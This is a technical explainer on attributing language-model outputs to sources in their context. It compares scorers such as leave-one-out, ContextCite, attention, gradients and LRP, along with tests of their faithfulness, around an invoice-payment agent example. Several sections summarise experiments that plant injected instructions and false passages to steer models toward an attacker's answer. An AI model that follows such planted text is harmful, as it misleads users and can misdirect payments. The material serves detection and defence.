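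These tests covered summaries, answers to questions and a model's written reasoning. They did not include payment calls or other privileged actions, and the coefficients apply only to the model they came from. A developer using AT2 for an agent would want to train it, or at least test it, on that agent's actions.

AT2's scores are also less direct evidence of cause than leave-one-out's. Its coefficients come from real removals in other contexts, so for the output at hand, the score only predicts what a removal would do. The prediction adds up one term per source, so it cannot represent sources that matter only in combination. Some models also lack the attention weights AT2 needs. *Jevidence* (2026), which adapts AT2 for comparison with its own scorer, notes that the linear-attention layers in Qwen models have no attention weights to block, so hiding a token in those layers would not fully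 remove its influence.

The model computes its attention weights before the software picks the next token, so the weights are the same whichever token it picks. This is true of every attention head. If "cat" has a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, the weights may reflect text relevant to both. Attention at that step therefore cannot show an approver why the agent chose one account number over another.

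### Gradients and the trouble with slopes

A gradient does depend on the chosen output. With eᵢ for the embedding of token i (the vector that enters the first layer), it is

gᵢ = ∂ log p(R | C, Q) / ∂eᵢ

and measures how fast the output's log-probability changes when eᵢ changes slightly. Backpropagation computes the gradients for all the tokens in one backward pass, which requires access to the model's weights and a good deal of memory.

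Researchers turn the gradients into scores in two main ways. The gradient norm measures the size of gᵢ and ignores its direction. Cohen-Wang and colleagues added up the absolute values of its components, and Liu and colleagues took the square root of the sum of their squares. Both versions give a high score to a source if the output is sensitive to it, whether the source makes the output more or less likely. Gradient times input sums the dot product gᵢ · eᵢ, which can be negative, over the source. It estimates how far the log-probability would fall if the embeddings shrank to zero. In the ContextCite experiments, it was less effective than the gradient norm.

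Gradients can also help show why a model chose one account number over another. The contrastive gradient norm, one of the scorers in *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* (2023), measures how much each part of the input affects the model's choice of one token over a specified alternative. Someone has to name the alternative, but an approver looking at a suspicious account number often has one in mind.

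For a gradient to be evidence of what deletion would do, the effect of a source would have to change at a steady rate from fully present to absent. It often doesn't. Suppose a dial x runs from 0 (the source is absent) to 1 (fully present), and the probability of a payment is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(12x − 4))

With the source present, p is 0.9997. Deleting the source lowers p to 0.018, a fall of 4.02 in log-probability. But the curve is almost flat at x = 1, so the gradient there predicts a fall of only 0.004, about a thousandth of the actual fall.

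Gradients shrink whenever the model is nearly certain of a token, because the log-probability then has almost no room to rise. If the gradients of all the sources shrink by the same factor, their ranking stays the same. The ranking may change if the shrinking happens deeper in the network and affects some sources more than others. In a payment call with many tokens, the gradients will mostly reflect the tokens the model was less sure of, which may not be the ones an approver cares about.

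Integrated Gradients, a common remedy, averages the slope along a path from an empty baseline to the real input. With only one source, as in the example, it gives exactly 4.02. But with many sources, the path usually fades all of them in together, so the method doesn't measure the effect of deleting one and keeping the rest. It also needs a backward pass for every step on the path.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) combines gradients with attention. For each token, its scorer multiplies the attention weight by the value vector and by the slope of the next token's raw score with respect to the head's output. A heavily weighted token therefore scores low if its value vector is short or points in a direction that doesn't affect the next token's raw score. The method still relies on a local slope, so it can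 fail on the same kind of flat curve.

### Passing relevance back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output's score, treats it as a fixed amount of relevance and divides it among the inputs. Going backward one layer at a time, it splits the relevance of each unit among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what they contributed. If zᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit i to unit j, then

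Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

In practice a tiny constant ε in the denominator prevents division by zero. A unit with relevance 8 that received contributions of 3 and 1 passes back 6 and 2. In principle each unit passes back all of its relevance, so the inputs' relevances add up to the output's score.

Attention complicates this because a head multiplies two things that both depend on the input, the attention weights and the value vectors. One variant of LRP, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants and passes all the relevance through the value vectors, so a token gets no credit for its effect on the attention weights. Another variant, AttnLRP, splits the relevance equally between the values and the weights, then passes the weights' half back through the softmax to the queries and keys.

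You et al. show with simple arithmetic that equal splitting can give arbitrary results. Their example is the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the software computes it as (2 × 3) × 4, the bracket and the 4 each get 12, and the bracket's 12 is then split between the 2 and the 3, so the three factors score 6, 6 and 12. If the software computes 2 × (3 × 4), they score 12, 6 and 6. The function and the answer are the same, but the scores of the first and last factors are swapped. Leave-one-out gives all three factors the same score, because setting any one of them to zero lowers the result by 24.

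The effect also appeared in a trained network. You et al. built two small image classifiers that computed the same function but multiplied their matrices in a different order. Their AttnLRP scores should have been identical, but had a correlation of 0.79. An ordinary language model has a softmax between the two multiplications, so its software cannot simply reorder them. Still, the example shows that the scores depend partly on the propagation rule and not only on what the model computes.

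The problem with slopes recurs at the softmax, where AttnLRP uses a linear approximation. When the softmax's inputs are large but similar, attention spreads almost evenly and the local slope hardly distinguishes one input from another, although removing one could change the result a lot.

LRP can still be useful for debugging. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) used attribution scores to choose which parts of the input to perturb in 60 cases where a model had failed. Both LRP variants led to a fix in every case, and plain gradients did in 96.7% of them. This is evidence that the rankings picked out parts of the input that mattered, but it doesn't mean that the relevance scores estimate the effect of deleting those parts.

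### Comparing texts without the model

Similarity scorers need only the output and the sources. BM25, which comes from search engines, scores word overlap:

score(s) = Σ IDF(w) × f(w, s) × (k + 1) / ( f(w, s) + k × (1 − b + b × |s| / L) )

The sum runs over the words w of the output. f(w, s) is the number of times w occurs in source s, |s| is the length of the source, L is the average source length, and k and b are constants. IDF(w) is larger for words that occur in few sources, so a shared account number counts for more than a shared "the". Each additional occurrence of a word in a source adds less to the score than the one before.

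An embedding scorer can also recognize paraphrases. It turns the output and each source into vectors and measures the angle between them. Liu and colleagues did this with a small sentence-embedding model that did not write the answers.

For either score to be evidence of cause, the model would have to have used whatever its output resembles. An invented example shows how this can go wrong. A customer asks when the warranty on a pump ends, and the model answers, "The pump's warranty ends on 3 May 2026." The context holds three sources:

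- "Delivered: 03/05/2024"
- "We guarantee all equipment for two years."
- "The pump's warranty ends if the customer opens the housing."

The model needed the delivery date and the length of the guarantee to work out the answer. Neither source shares a word with the answer, so BM25 scores both zero. It ranks the sentence about the housing first, although deleting that sentence would probably change nothing. An embedding scorer would match "guarantee" with "warranty", but it could easily rank the housing sentence first too.

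A similarity scorer would rank a document even if it was never in the context. If someone added a note reading "The pump's warranty ends on 3 May 2026" to the customer's file a week after the answer, both kinds of scorer would rank it first.

In the invoice case, similarity has an advantage over leave-one-out. The account number in the proposed payment appears word for word in the invoice record and the ledger copy, so BM25 would rank both above the email if the email doesn't contain the number. An approver needs those two records to check the number, and leave-one-out ranked them last. But the approver can't determine from the scores which record the agent read, or whether it read either. High overlap also doesn't guarantee that a source supports the claim, as the misread sales figure showed.

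Some methods use a language model's internals to find supporting text. *Attention with Dependency Parsing Augmentation for Fine-Grained Attribution* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) averages attention across the heads of one layer near the middle of the model. For each output token, it keeps the two input tokens with the most attention and discards isolated ones, which are often attention sinks. It then adds the evidence for grammatically related words, so that "one" in "one million dollars" also draws on "earned" and "2012". In a test of corroboration on two datasets, the full method found the passages that human annotators had marked as evidence more often than GPT-4 did.

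Ding and colleagues also apply the method to closed models and to text written by people, by running the text through an open model and using its attention. The resulting scores can be a good guide to where the evidence is, but as evidence of cause they have the same gap as BM25, because the scoring doesn't use the model that wrote the output.

### What each scorer needs

The compute requirements below are for scoring one output with n sources. "Weights" means access to the model's internal parameters and computations, which providers of closed models generally don't offer.

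| Scorer | What it needs | Cost | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Probabilities | n + 1 forward passes | How much less likely is the output without this source alone? |
| ContextCite | Probabilities | About 32 forward passes | How much does this source add, on average, when about half the others are missing? |
| Shapley values | Probabilities | 2ⁿ forward passes, or roughly n per sampled order | What is this source's average contribution over all removal orders? |
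| Average attention | Weights | Almost nothing if the software saves the attention weights | How much attention fell on this source's tokens? |
| AT2 | Weights | Less than half a forward pass, after training with about 64,000 | What would removing this source probably do, judging by removals in other contexts? |
| Gradient norm, gradient times input | Weights | One forward and one backward pass | How sensitive is the output's probability to small changes in this source? |
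| LRP | Weights and a propagation rule for every type of layer | One forward and one backward pass | How much of the output's score does the rule assign to this source? |
| BM25, embedding similarity | Text only | No passes of the model that wrote the output | How closely does this source resemble the output? |

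## Testing whether a scorer is faithful

A ranking alone doesn't show that a scorer works, because random numbers would also rank the sources in a context. Users can start with the easiest checks, which remove sources and compare the result with what the scores predicted. These checks don't require a known right answer and can run on the output under review. Planting a source whose effect is known takes more preparation but provides an answer to check against. If a scorer doesn't remove sources itself, it is also worth comparing its scores with leave-one-out results.

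### Removing the highest-scored sources

The top-k drop is the fall in the log-probability of the output when the k highest-scored sources disappear together:

top-k drop = log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C without the top k sources, Q)

If deleting one scorer's top three sources makes the output less likely than deleting another's does, the first scorer found sources that mattered more. Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured this drop in likelihood for each sentence of a response after deleting the top one, three and five sources, and averaged the results. When only one source is deleted, no scorer can beat exact leave-one-out, because it ranks sources by how large a drop deleting each one causes.

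Deleting any three paragraphs from a short context will probably disturb the output, so the drop in probability means little until it is compared with the drop from deleting three at random. The drop also depends on length. When a scorer favors long sources, as summed attention does, the test deletes more text at each step. Long outputs also have more tokens whose probability can fall, which makes drops from different models or datasets hard to compare.

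### Predicting the effects of random removals

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests the whole list of scores instead of only the top. The user removes several random sets of sources and records the probability of the original output each time. The predicted effect of each removal is the sum of the scores of the sources that remain. The LDS is the rank correlation between these sums and the recorded probabilities. With m removals and no ties, it is

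LDS = 1 − 6 Σd² / (m(m² − 1))

where d is the difference between a removal's predicted rank and its actual rank. Suppose a scorer gives sources A, B and C the scores 2.0, 1.0 and 0.2, and five removals turn out as follows (the probabilities are invented):

| Sources kept | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Probability of the output | Actual rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3.0 | 1 | 0.70 | 1 | 0 |
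| A and C | 2.2 | 2 | 0.35 | 3 | 1 |
| A | 2.0 | 3 | 0.30 | 4 | 1 |
| B and C | 1.2 | 4 | 0.40 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 0.2 | 5 | 0.05 | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 6, so the LDS is 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. The scorer's main mistake was that it ranked B and C together below A alone.

The LDS depends only on ranks, so multiplying every score by ten would leave it unchanged. A high LDS therefore does not justify drawing conclusions from the size of a score.

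### Four scorers on three open models

In July 2026 Trinh and colleagues ran both tests on four scorers, using three open models and five datasets. ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM remove text. TokenShapley instead compares the model's final-layer vectors for the output's tokens with those for the context's tokens. These are the results for TyDi QA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles:

| Scorer | Llama 3 8B: LDS | Llama 3 8B: top-5 drop | Qwen3-8B: LDS | Qwen3-8B: top-5 drop | Qwen3-32B: LDS | Qwen3-32B: top-5 drop |
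|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.97 | 126.6 | 0.96 | 120.0 | 0.90 | 55.8 |
| AttriBoT | 0.88 | 51.6 | 0.94 | 146.4 | 0.88 | 54.6 |
| TracLLM | 0.64 | 51.8 | 0.76 | 147.3 | 0.67 | 55.2 |
| TokenShapley | 0.39 | 47.3 | 0.56 | 140.3 | 0.46 | 46.2 |

ContextCite ranked first on LDS, AttriBoT second, TracLLM third and TokenShapley last in all 15 combinations of model and dataset, though the gaps varied a lot. TokenShapley's LDS fell to about 0.12 on HotpotQA, while AttriBoT came within 0.01 of ContextCite on several datasets.

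The scorers' ranking by top-5 drop was much less stable. With Llama 3 8B on TyDi QA, ContextCite's drop was more than twice any other scorer's. With Qwen3-8B on the same questions, it was the smallest of the four. The ranking with Qwen3-8B also varied by dataset, with ContextCite first on two and third on another two. Someone who had tested these scorers only on Llama would have picked the wrong one for removing a few influential sources from Qwen's context.

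With Llama on TyDi QA, ContextCite beat AttriBoT even at k = 1, by 64.2 to 38.9, which is hard to explain. Exact leave-one-out cannot score lower than another method at k = 1, so AttriBoT's shortfall must come from its approximations or from some difference in how the scorers were run. The Llama drops deserve little weight until someone finds the cause.

### Why removal tests favor removal scorers

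Both tests favor scorers that work by removal, as Trinh and colleagues point out. The top-1 drop measures exactly what leave-one-out computes. Similarly, ContextCite fits its weights so that their sum predicts the outcome of random removals, and LDS mostly checks how well those weights predict removals that were not used to fit them.

This also helps explain how ContextCite could come first on LDS and last on the top-5 drop. It learns from contexts with about half the sources missing, while the top-5 drop removes five sources from a complete context.

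The tests are still useful despite their circularity. A user who wants to know what would happen without a certain document needs a scorer that predicts the effects of removal, and a high LDS is good evidence that a scorer does this. But TokenShapley may rank last because it is a poor scorer or because it measures something other than the effect of deletion, and no removal test can show which.

The tests also miss the same things as the scorers they favor. When a supporting passage scores low because the model can produce the fact without it, the test confirms the low score and doesn't show the user that the passage supports the answer. Trinh and colleagues found that rankings shifted when they fine-tuned models on some of the material in the context. A test that deletes text also can't reveal an error caused by the deletion itself, which is another reason to repeat it with replaced text.

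### Keeping only the top sources

Removing the top sources tests comprehensiveness, which is whether the scorer found everything the output depended on. A sufficiency test keeps only the top sources. If the output remains likely, those sources were enough to produce it.

Trinh and colleagues note that the top sources may be sufficient but not necessary, because the rest of the context holds the same information, or necessary but not sufficient, because the answer also needs other sources. A user who tests only for sufficiency or only for necessity will miss one of these cases.

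Trinh and colleagues also ran versions of both tests that count correct answers instead of measuring probabilities. They express each result as a share of the accuracy the model gains from the full context:

sufficiency = (accuracy with only the top k − accuracy with no context) / gain

necessity = (accuracy with everything − accuracy without the top k) / gain

Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly with no context and 80% with all of it, a gain of 40 points. With only the top three sources it gets 70%, which is 30 of those 40 points, so sufficiency is 0.75. With every source except those three it gets 60%, a loss of 20 of the 40 points, so necessity is 0.5. Trinh and colleagues combine the two scores into their geometric mean, here 0.61.

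They applied this to multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity, each with six passages of context. TracLLM had the highest combined score in seven of nine settings. For Qwen3-32B and the top three passages, it scored 0.66, ahead of TokenShapley (0.45), AttriBoT (0.43) and ContextCite (0.38). ContextCite, which had ranked first in every LDS comparison, came last, and TokenShapley moved from last to second.

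The questions differ from those in the LDS tests, so the change of measure may not account for the whole reversal. The new measure still involves removing text, but it measures whether the model answers correctly, which is closer to what a reviewer of answers cares about than the likelihood of one particular wording.

### Checking how much text the test leaves in

Deleting most of a text can leave an input unlike anything the model saw in training. Soft removal tries to avoid this by using the scores as probabilities. A word with a score of 0.8 keeps its embedding with a probability of 0.8 and otherwise has it set to zero. The tester then measures how far the model's distribution over the next token has moved. Let D₀ be the shift when every embedding is zero, D₁ the shift when high-scored words tend to stay, and D₂ the shift when they tend to go. Then

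soft sufficiency = max(0, D₀ − D₁) / D₀

soft comprehensiveness = D₂ / D₀

Huang and Chan found that these measures are biased toward scorers that give high scores to everything. Such scorers keep more words, and an input with more words usually produces an output closer to the original. On movie reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average, while most of the real scorers kept about 20 or fewer. Random scores came second of eight on soft sufficiency, with 0.132, compared with 0.052 for attention.

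Their correction makes every scorer keep the same expected share of words, π. It raises each of a scorer's scores to a power α, chosen so that the new scores average π. For example, squaring the scores 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 lowers their average from 0.50 to about 0.34 without changing their order. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and summarize the results as the area under the curve.

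After the correction, random scores came last on average sufficiency for both models tested, as they should. But on average comprehensiveness, random scores still beat three of the eight real scorers for one model and two for the other. Most scorers beat random ones only when more than half the words were kept. Huang and Chan aren't sure whether the model needs that much surrounding text to do the task or whether the scorers put the top words in the wrong order.

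These were tests on single words, and zeroed embeddings are not natural inputs either. The useful lesson for someone scoring documents or tool results is to include a random scorer in every test and make sure each scorer removes about the same amount of text.

### Planting a source

In a planted-source test, the tester inserts a text, confirms that it changed the output, and checks whether the scorer ranks it near the top.

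Wang and colleagues tested TracLLM by planting text in two ways. In the first test, they used documents averaging between about 10,600 and 18,400 words. At five random places in each document, they inserted an instruction to give a particular wrong answer, then split the document into 100-word passages. In the second test, they added five false passages per question to a database of millions of texts, and the model read the 50 most relevant search results. Each scorer had to name five passages. Precision is the share of the named passages that were planted, and recall is the share of the planted passages that were named.

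*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) reused this setup to test attention scorers. Its own scorer, also called AttnTrace, changes plain averaged attention in two ways. It averages only the five tokens in each passage that receive the most attention, because the others mostly add noise. It also repeats the measurement on 30 random subsets, each with 40% of the passages, because attention spreads out among passages that push the model toward the same answer, and a subset is likely to contain fewer of them.

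The table gives the range of precision across three datasets for each kind of plant. The model was Llama-3.1-8B.

| Scorer | Planted instructions | Planted false passages |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.05–0.08 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17–0.21 | 0.24–0.34 |
| Shapley values (5 or 10 orders) | 0.68–0.79 | 0.71–0.82 |
| ContextCite (500 removals) | 0.72–0.90 | 0.74–0.83 |
| TracLLM | 0.94–0.98 | 0.78–0.89 |
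| Average attention | 0.72–0.81 | 0.75–0.87 |
| AT2 | 0.86–0.95 | 0.60–0.66 |
| AttnTrace | 0.96–0.99 | 0.89–0.96 |

Leave-one-out did badly because five planted texts supported the same answer, so removing one left four that still supported it. Yet AttriBoT, which approximates leave-one-out, had an LDS of 0.88 or more on TyDi QA, so a method that does well on removal tests can still miss repeated plants. AT2 had consistently beaten average attention on removal tests, but here it did worse than average attention on all three datasets with false passages. The AttnTrace researchers suspect that the attention heads AT2 learned to rely on matter less for other tasks.

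AttnTrace was also much faster than TracLLM. On the longest documents it took 44 seconds per answer and TracLLM took 645.

Planting five copies of one message is unusual, and the results depend on the number of copies. A simpler scorer, which gives the model one passage at a time and checks how likely the output is, nearly matched TracLLM when there were five copies. With a single planted text, its recall was 0.84 for instructions and 0.78 for false passages, compared with 0.93 and 0.92 for TracLLM. Precision is uninformative in the single-text test, because a scorer that must name five passages will be wrong about most of them.

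It failed when Wang and colleagues planted two texts that changed the answer only in combination. Its recall fell to 0.14 for instructions and 0.36 for false passages, compared with 0.95 and 0.91 for TracLLM. Such a test should therefore include texts planted singly, repeatedly and in combination.

Removing the passages that a scorer names can confirm its finding. With three planted instructions per document, the model gave the attacker's answer in 77% to 96% of cases, depending on the dataset. After Wang and colleagues deleted the five passages that TracLLM had named, it did so in at most 3%. With planted false passages on HotpotQA, deletion reduced the rate from 68% to 19%, but the model gave the attacker's answer to 17% of the questions even with nothing planted. A wrong answer that matches the planted text therefore does not prove that the text caused it, and the tester should first run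 the model without the planted text.

TracLLM also has a guarantee for two idealized cases, which real outputs rarely match. In one, the output appears exactly when all texts of a certain set are present, and in the other, when at least one of them is. In both cases, TracLLM returns the whole set if it uses exact Shapley values and returns at least as many texts as the set contains.

Tests of AttnTrace on closed models raise a more serious doubt about planted sources. The researchers couldn't see GPT-5's attention weights, so they used those of Llama-3.1-8B to trace GPT-5's answers. With three planted passages, the scorer found 92% of those with instructions and 97% of those with false information. When Llama wrote the answers itself, the scorer found 93% and 97%. It did about as well without access to the model whose behavior it was supposed to explain.

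This helps an investigator who has to trace an incident in a closed model, but it is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because it suggests that a scorer can pass by recognizing text that would sway almost any model. A useful control would be to plant the same text in contexts where the model ignored it. A faithful scorer should then rank the text low, while one that merely recognizes suspicious text would still rank it first. Results on ordinary planted text are also little evidence of how a scorer would perform against an attacker who tries to evade it, although AttnTrace withstood one such attempt by its own developers.

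### Comparing LRP with leave-one-out

Users often choose a gradient or relevance method because leave-one-out would take too long. They can still run leave-one-out on a sample of outputs and see how well the faster method's scores match.

You and colleagues did this for LRP. They used BERT, an older 12-layer model, to classify the sentiment of single sentences (the SST dataset) and of full movie reviews (IMDB). The table gives the average correlation with leave-one-out, where 1 is perfect agreement:

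| Scorer | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |

CP-LRP sends no relevance back through the softmax, so its lead on the short sentences suggests that the softmax step causes much of AttnLRP's divergence. You et al. then switched individual layers from AttnLRP's rule to CP-LRP's. Agreement with leave-one-out improved most when they switched middle and later layers. On the longer reviews, the two variants were nearly equal, and neither was close to leave-one-out. You et al. suggest that longer texts contain more words with overlapping information.

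Low agreement does not show which scorer is wrong. You et al. also deleted words one at a time, starting with the most relevant in one run and the least relevant in the other. A good ranking should produce a large gap between the two runs. On the movie reviews, the gap was 6.36 for AttnLRP and 6.75 for CP-LRP, but only 3.14 for leave-one-out itself. The effects of removing single words were a poor guide to the effects of removing many. The study covered BERT and some toy networks, so a user of a large language model would have to repeat the comparison.

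*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* applied LRP to real failures on benchmarks for instruction following, agent tasks, mathematics and coding. It looked for the first wrong token in each failed response and used LRP to identify which parts of the input had made the model prefer that token to a better one. In one case, a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote a comma after the user had forbidden them. LRP gave the word "commas" in the instruction almost no weight against the comma in this model, but clear weight against it in a larger model from the same family.

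The scores could be checked by masking the highest-scored tokens, and masking about two of them was usually enough to change the model's choice. But plain gradients did nearly as well as LRP on this check, so it hardly distinguishes one scorer from another.

The study also reports that the input scores alone made the cause visible in most of the failures it analyzed, except in mathematics. This is weaker evidence than the masking test because the researchers judged visibility by inspecting heatmaps, which tests plausibility more than faithfulness. They also kept only failures with a single identifiable wrong token whose replacement put the model back on track, which made up 17% to 41% of failures depending on the benchmark. That selection would exclude failures in which an agent goes wrong gradually over many steps.

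### What the impossibility result rules out

Some limits hold however well a scorer does on these tests. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves one for scorers that are both complete and linear. A scorer is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, such as the output for an empty input. It is linear if the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of the scores for each model. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients have both properties, which their supporters usually count as strengths.

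The theorem shows that no rule for predicting from the scores alone how a model would respond to a changed input is guaranteed to do better than random guessing. For instance, the scores can't reliably show whether raising one input would raise the output, because models that respond in opposite ways can produce the same scores.

A small example with Shapley values shows how this happens. Suppose an output has a probability of 0 with neither of two sources and 0.8 with both. Three models differ only in what they do with one source:

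| | Probability with either source alone | Shapley value of each source | Fall when one source is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Model 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Model 3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |

All three models give both sources a score of 0.4. Someone who sees only those scores cannot tell whether deleting one source would destroy the output or leave it unchanged.

The proof assumes that the model could be any member of a fairly rich class, a condition that neural networks easily meet. This is a worst-case result, so although the class contains misleading models, a particular language model may not be one of them. The proof also assumes that the user has only the scores, but someone who has already tested a scorer on the same model and the same kind of task has more information.

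The theorem does not cover leave-one-out, ContextCite's weights, plain gradients or attention, because their scores need not add up to any particular total. That does not make them faithful, and most of them have failed at least one of the tests above. The theorem also does not limit direct experiments. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on the inputs that would answer it. For example, an approver who wants to know whether the agent would still have proposed the payment without the supplier's email can delete the email and run the model again.

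## Reading a low or a high score

Even a correctly calculated score can be misread. In the invoice case, the invoice record and the ledger copy each scored 0.025 under leave-one-out, half the email's score.

### Duplicate sources

The records score low because each one covers for the other. When the invoice record is missing, the agent still finds the account number in the ledger copy, and the probability of the payment barely moves. To expose this, a reviewer can remove both records in the same pass. Suppose the probability then falls from 0.80 to 0.04. The joint effect is

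log(0.80 / 0.04) = 3.00

or about sixty times the sum of the two separate scores.

Shapley values do better here because they average over removal orders. With the request and the email left in place, removing one record lowers the log-probability by 0.025, and then removing the other lowers it by a further 2.97, so each record gets the average, 1.50. *Shapley Context Pruning* also reports that leave-one-out gives duplicated sentences scores near zero, while Shapley values do not.

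A linear surrogate also ranks the records high, but for this pair it predicts badly. Fitted on the logit scale to the four combinations of present and missing records, it gives each record a weight of 2.28 and misses every combination by 1.08. In probabilities:

| Records present | Actual probability | Probability from the linear fit |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Either one alone | 0.78 | 0.55 |
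| Neither | 0.04 | 0.11 |

Someone who trusted the fit would expect a large drop from losing one record, when the real drop is two points.

### Sources that matter only together

High scores can mislead too. If the invoice instead gave only a supplier number, and a separate register listed the matching account, the agent would need both. The probability of the payment would be 0.04 if either were missing. Leave-one-out would then overstate their combined effect, as it did with the sentences about Alice, Bob and Charlie.

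| | Two duplicates | Two sources needed together |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out score of each | 0.025 | 3.00 |
| Joint effect of removing both | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Shapley value of each | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Linear weight of each | 2.28 | 2.28 |
| Joint effect minus the two separate scores | 2.95 | −3.00 |

As with the three models in the impossibility example, the Shapley values are the same in both cases, and so are the linear weights. The value in the last row differs. It is near zero when two sources act independently, positive when they overlap and negative when they depend on each other.

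*Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Nematov, Kalai and colleagues, 2025) compares several removal-based scorers on retrieved documents and concludes that all of them still have serious difficulty with redundancy and joint dependence. It describes these interactions as violations of Shapley's axioms, although the shares still add up exactly.

*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) uses logical formulas instead of numbers to assign credit among cooperating agents. It relies on a language model to judge what supports what, so the formulas are not themselves a test of cause. But the notation also suits sources well. The duplicates become "invoice OR ledger" and the other pair becomes "invoice AND register", so a reader can see at once what losing one source would do.

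### How often facts repeat

A reviewer can check all six pairs among four sources, but 98 sentences form 4,753 pairs, so in a long context the reviewer has to guess which sources might overlap. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how common such overlap is in two collections of questions about long documents with charts and tables. In one, 19.5% of the test questions depended on a fact that the document also stated outside the location marked as the evidence. In the other, 28% had an unmarked passage or image that supplied a required fact by itself. A language model did the labeling, and two people who rechecked 60 questions found that its errors were mostly missed copies. Correcting for that raises both figures to about a third. Copies were most common in financial reports, where 14 of 26 questions had them.

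The researchers then covered up the evidence on questions that four models had answered correctly and whose facts appeared more than once:

| Model | Still correct with the marked location covered | Still correct with every known location covered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86% | 31% |
| InternVL3-8B | 77% | 31% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 76% | 20% |

For 41% to 56% of these answers, covering one location would have suggested that the answer didn't depend on the fact, but covering all of them showed that it did. Covering random lines of the same total area changed far fewer answers (4% to 10%), so the loss of text alone doesn't explain the result. The percentages are rough because each model had only 25 to 32 such questions, selected because they contained copies.

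ContextCite has the same problem. When the context also contained a copy of the marked passage, the passage had an average rank of 13.0, compared with 2.7 for facts that appeared only once, and received about a third of the usual score. The scores of all the copies added up to about what a single passage normally receives. Adding up the scores of known copies is therefore a reasonable fix for ContextCite, but not for leave-one-out, whose scores for the two invoice records add up to only 0.05.

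To find copies automatically, Yuan and colleagues had a model write down the fact that a passage supplied, searched for other passages with the same figures or similar wording, and had the model check each candidate. Covering every passage the model accepted closed 78% of the gap between covering one location and covering all the annotated ones. Simply covering every passage with a matching figure removed the answer at least as often, but hid three times the area, because a number like "41%" can mean different things in different places. An account number is more distinctive, so an exact search would probably be enough in the invoice case.

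None of this reveals which copy the model read, because the removals would give the same results in either case.

### What the model already knows

Knowledge stored in a model's weights acts like a duplicate passage that nobody can delete. Trinh and colleagues give the example of a passage stating that a certain command works in version 1 of the programming library pandas, a fact the model may well have learned in training.

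They tested how such knowledge affects the scores by controlling what a model knew. Each of their 1,987 cybersecurity questions had six passages, three from a collection they would use for training and three from one they would hold back. They scored the passages with four scorers, fine-tuned the model on the first collection, and scored the same passages again.

The rankings changed considerably after training. Agreement between the rankings from before and after was 0.34 to 0.56 across the scorers and three models, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top ranks. Two random orderings of six passages would average about 0.33, so the lowest figures are barely above chance. TracLLM, which had done best at finding the passages that led to correct answers, had some of the least stable rankings. Scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM shifted downward after training, while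 those from TokenShapley, which compares internal vectors instead of output probabilities, changed only slightly.

Trinh and colleagues also tested whether the scores could separate the two kinds of passage. They labeled a passage as context knowledge if it scored high enough and as training knowledge otherwise. The best scorer was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

This last test was hard for any method based on removal. It used only questions that the trained model could answer without context, so the model may not have needed any of the six passages, including the three it had never seen. If all six had little effect, near-chance results would be expected. The results still show that a reader cannot tell from a low score whether a passage was irrelevant or just familiar to the model.

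Whether the unstable rankings are a fault depends on what the scores are for. Trinh and colleagues hold that a passage which contributes to an answer should keep its score when the model learns the same fact in training, because the knowledge in the passage still contributes. But the training changes the effect of removing the passage, so an unchanged score would mislead anyone who wanted to know what the model would do without it. The lower score can be correct as a measure of the passage's effect. It becomes an error when someone reads it as a measure of support and discards the passage that a reviewer needs to check the answer.

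Running the model without any context shows whether it can produce the answer unaided. If it can, low scores for supporting passages mean little. A reviewer can also change the fact instead of deleting it, for instance by editing the passage to say that the command does not work in version 1. If the answer changes, the model responds to the passage. This doesn't prove that it relied on the original passage, since it may attend to a contradiction more than to a familiar statement.

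In the invoice case, the model is unlikely to have learned a small supplier's bank details in training. The drop to 0.04 when both records are missing is further evidence that it did not.

### When the reasoning repeats a source

Many models write out reasoning before they answer or act, and this reasoning can hide a source's influence just as an agent's notes can. Suppose the agent writes "Both records list account 4471, so I will use that" before it proposes the payment. If a reviewer removes both records but leaves this sentence in place, the probability of the payment might fall only from 0.80 to 0.79, and even the joint test would make the records look unimportant.

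The effect has moved to the reasoning. With T for the reasoning and A for the action,

log p(T, A | C, Q) = log p(T | C, Q) + log p(A | C, Q, T)

so the effect of removing a source on the whole response is its effect on the reasoning plus its effect on the action once the reasoning exists. In the example, the second part is 0.01, while the first could easily be 5 or more. Scoring the reasoning as well as the action exposes the difference. However, the larger number covers every word of the reasoning, including remarks that had no bearing on the payment.

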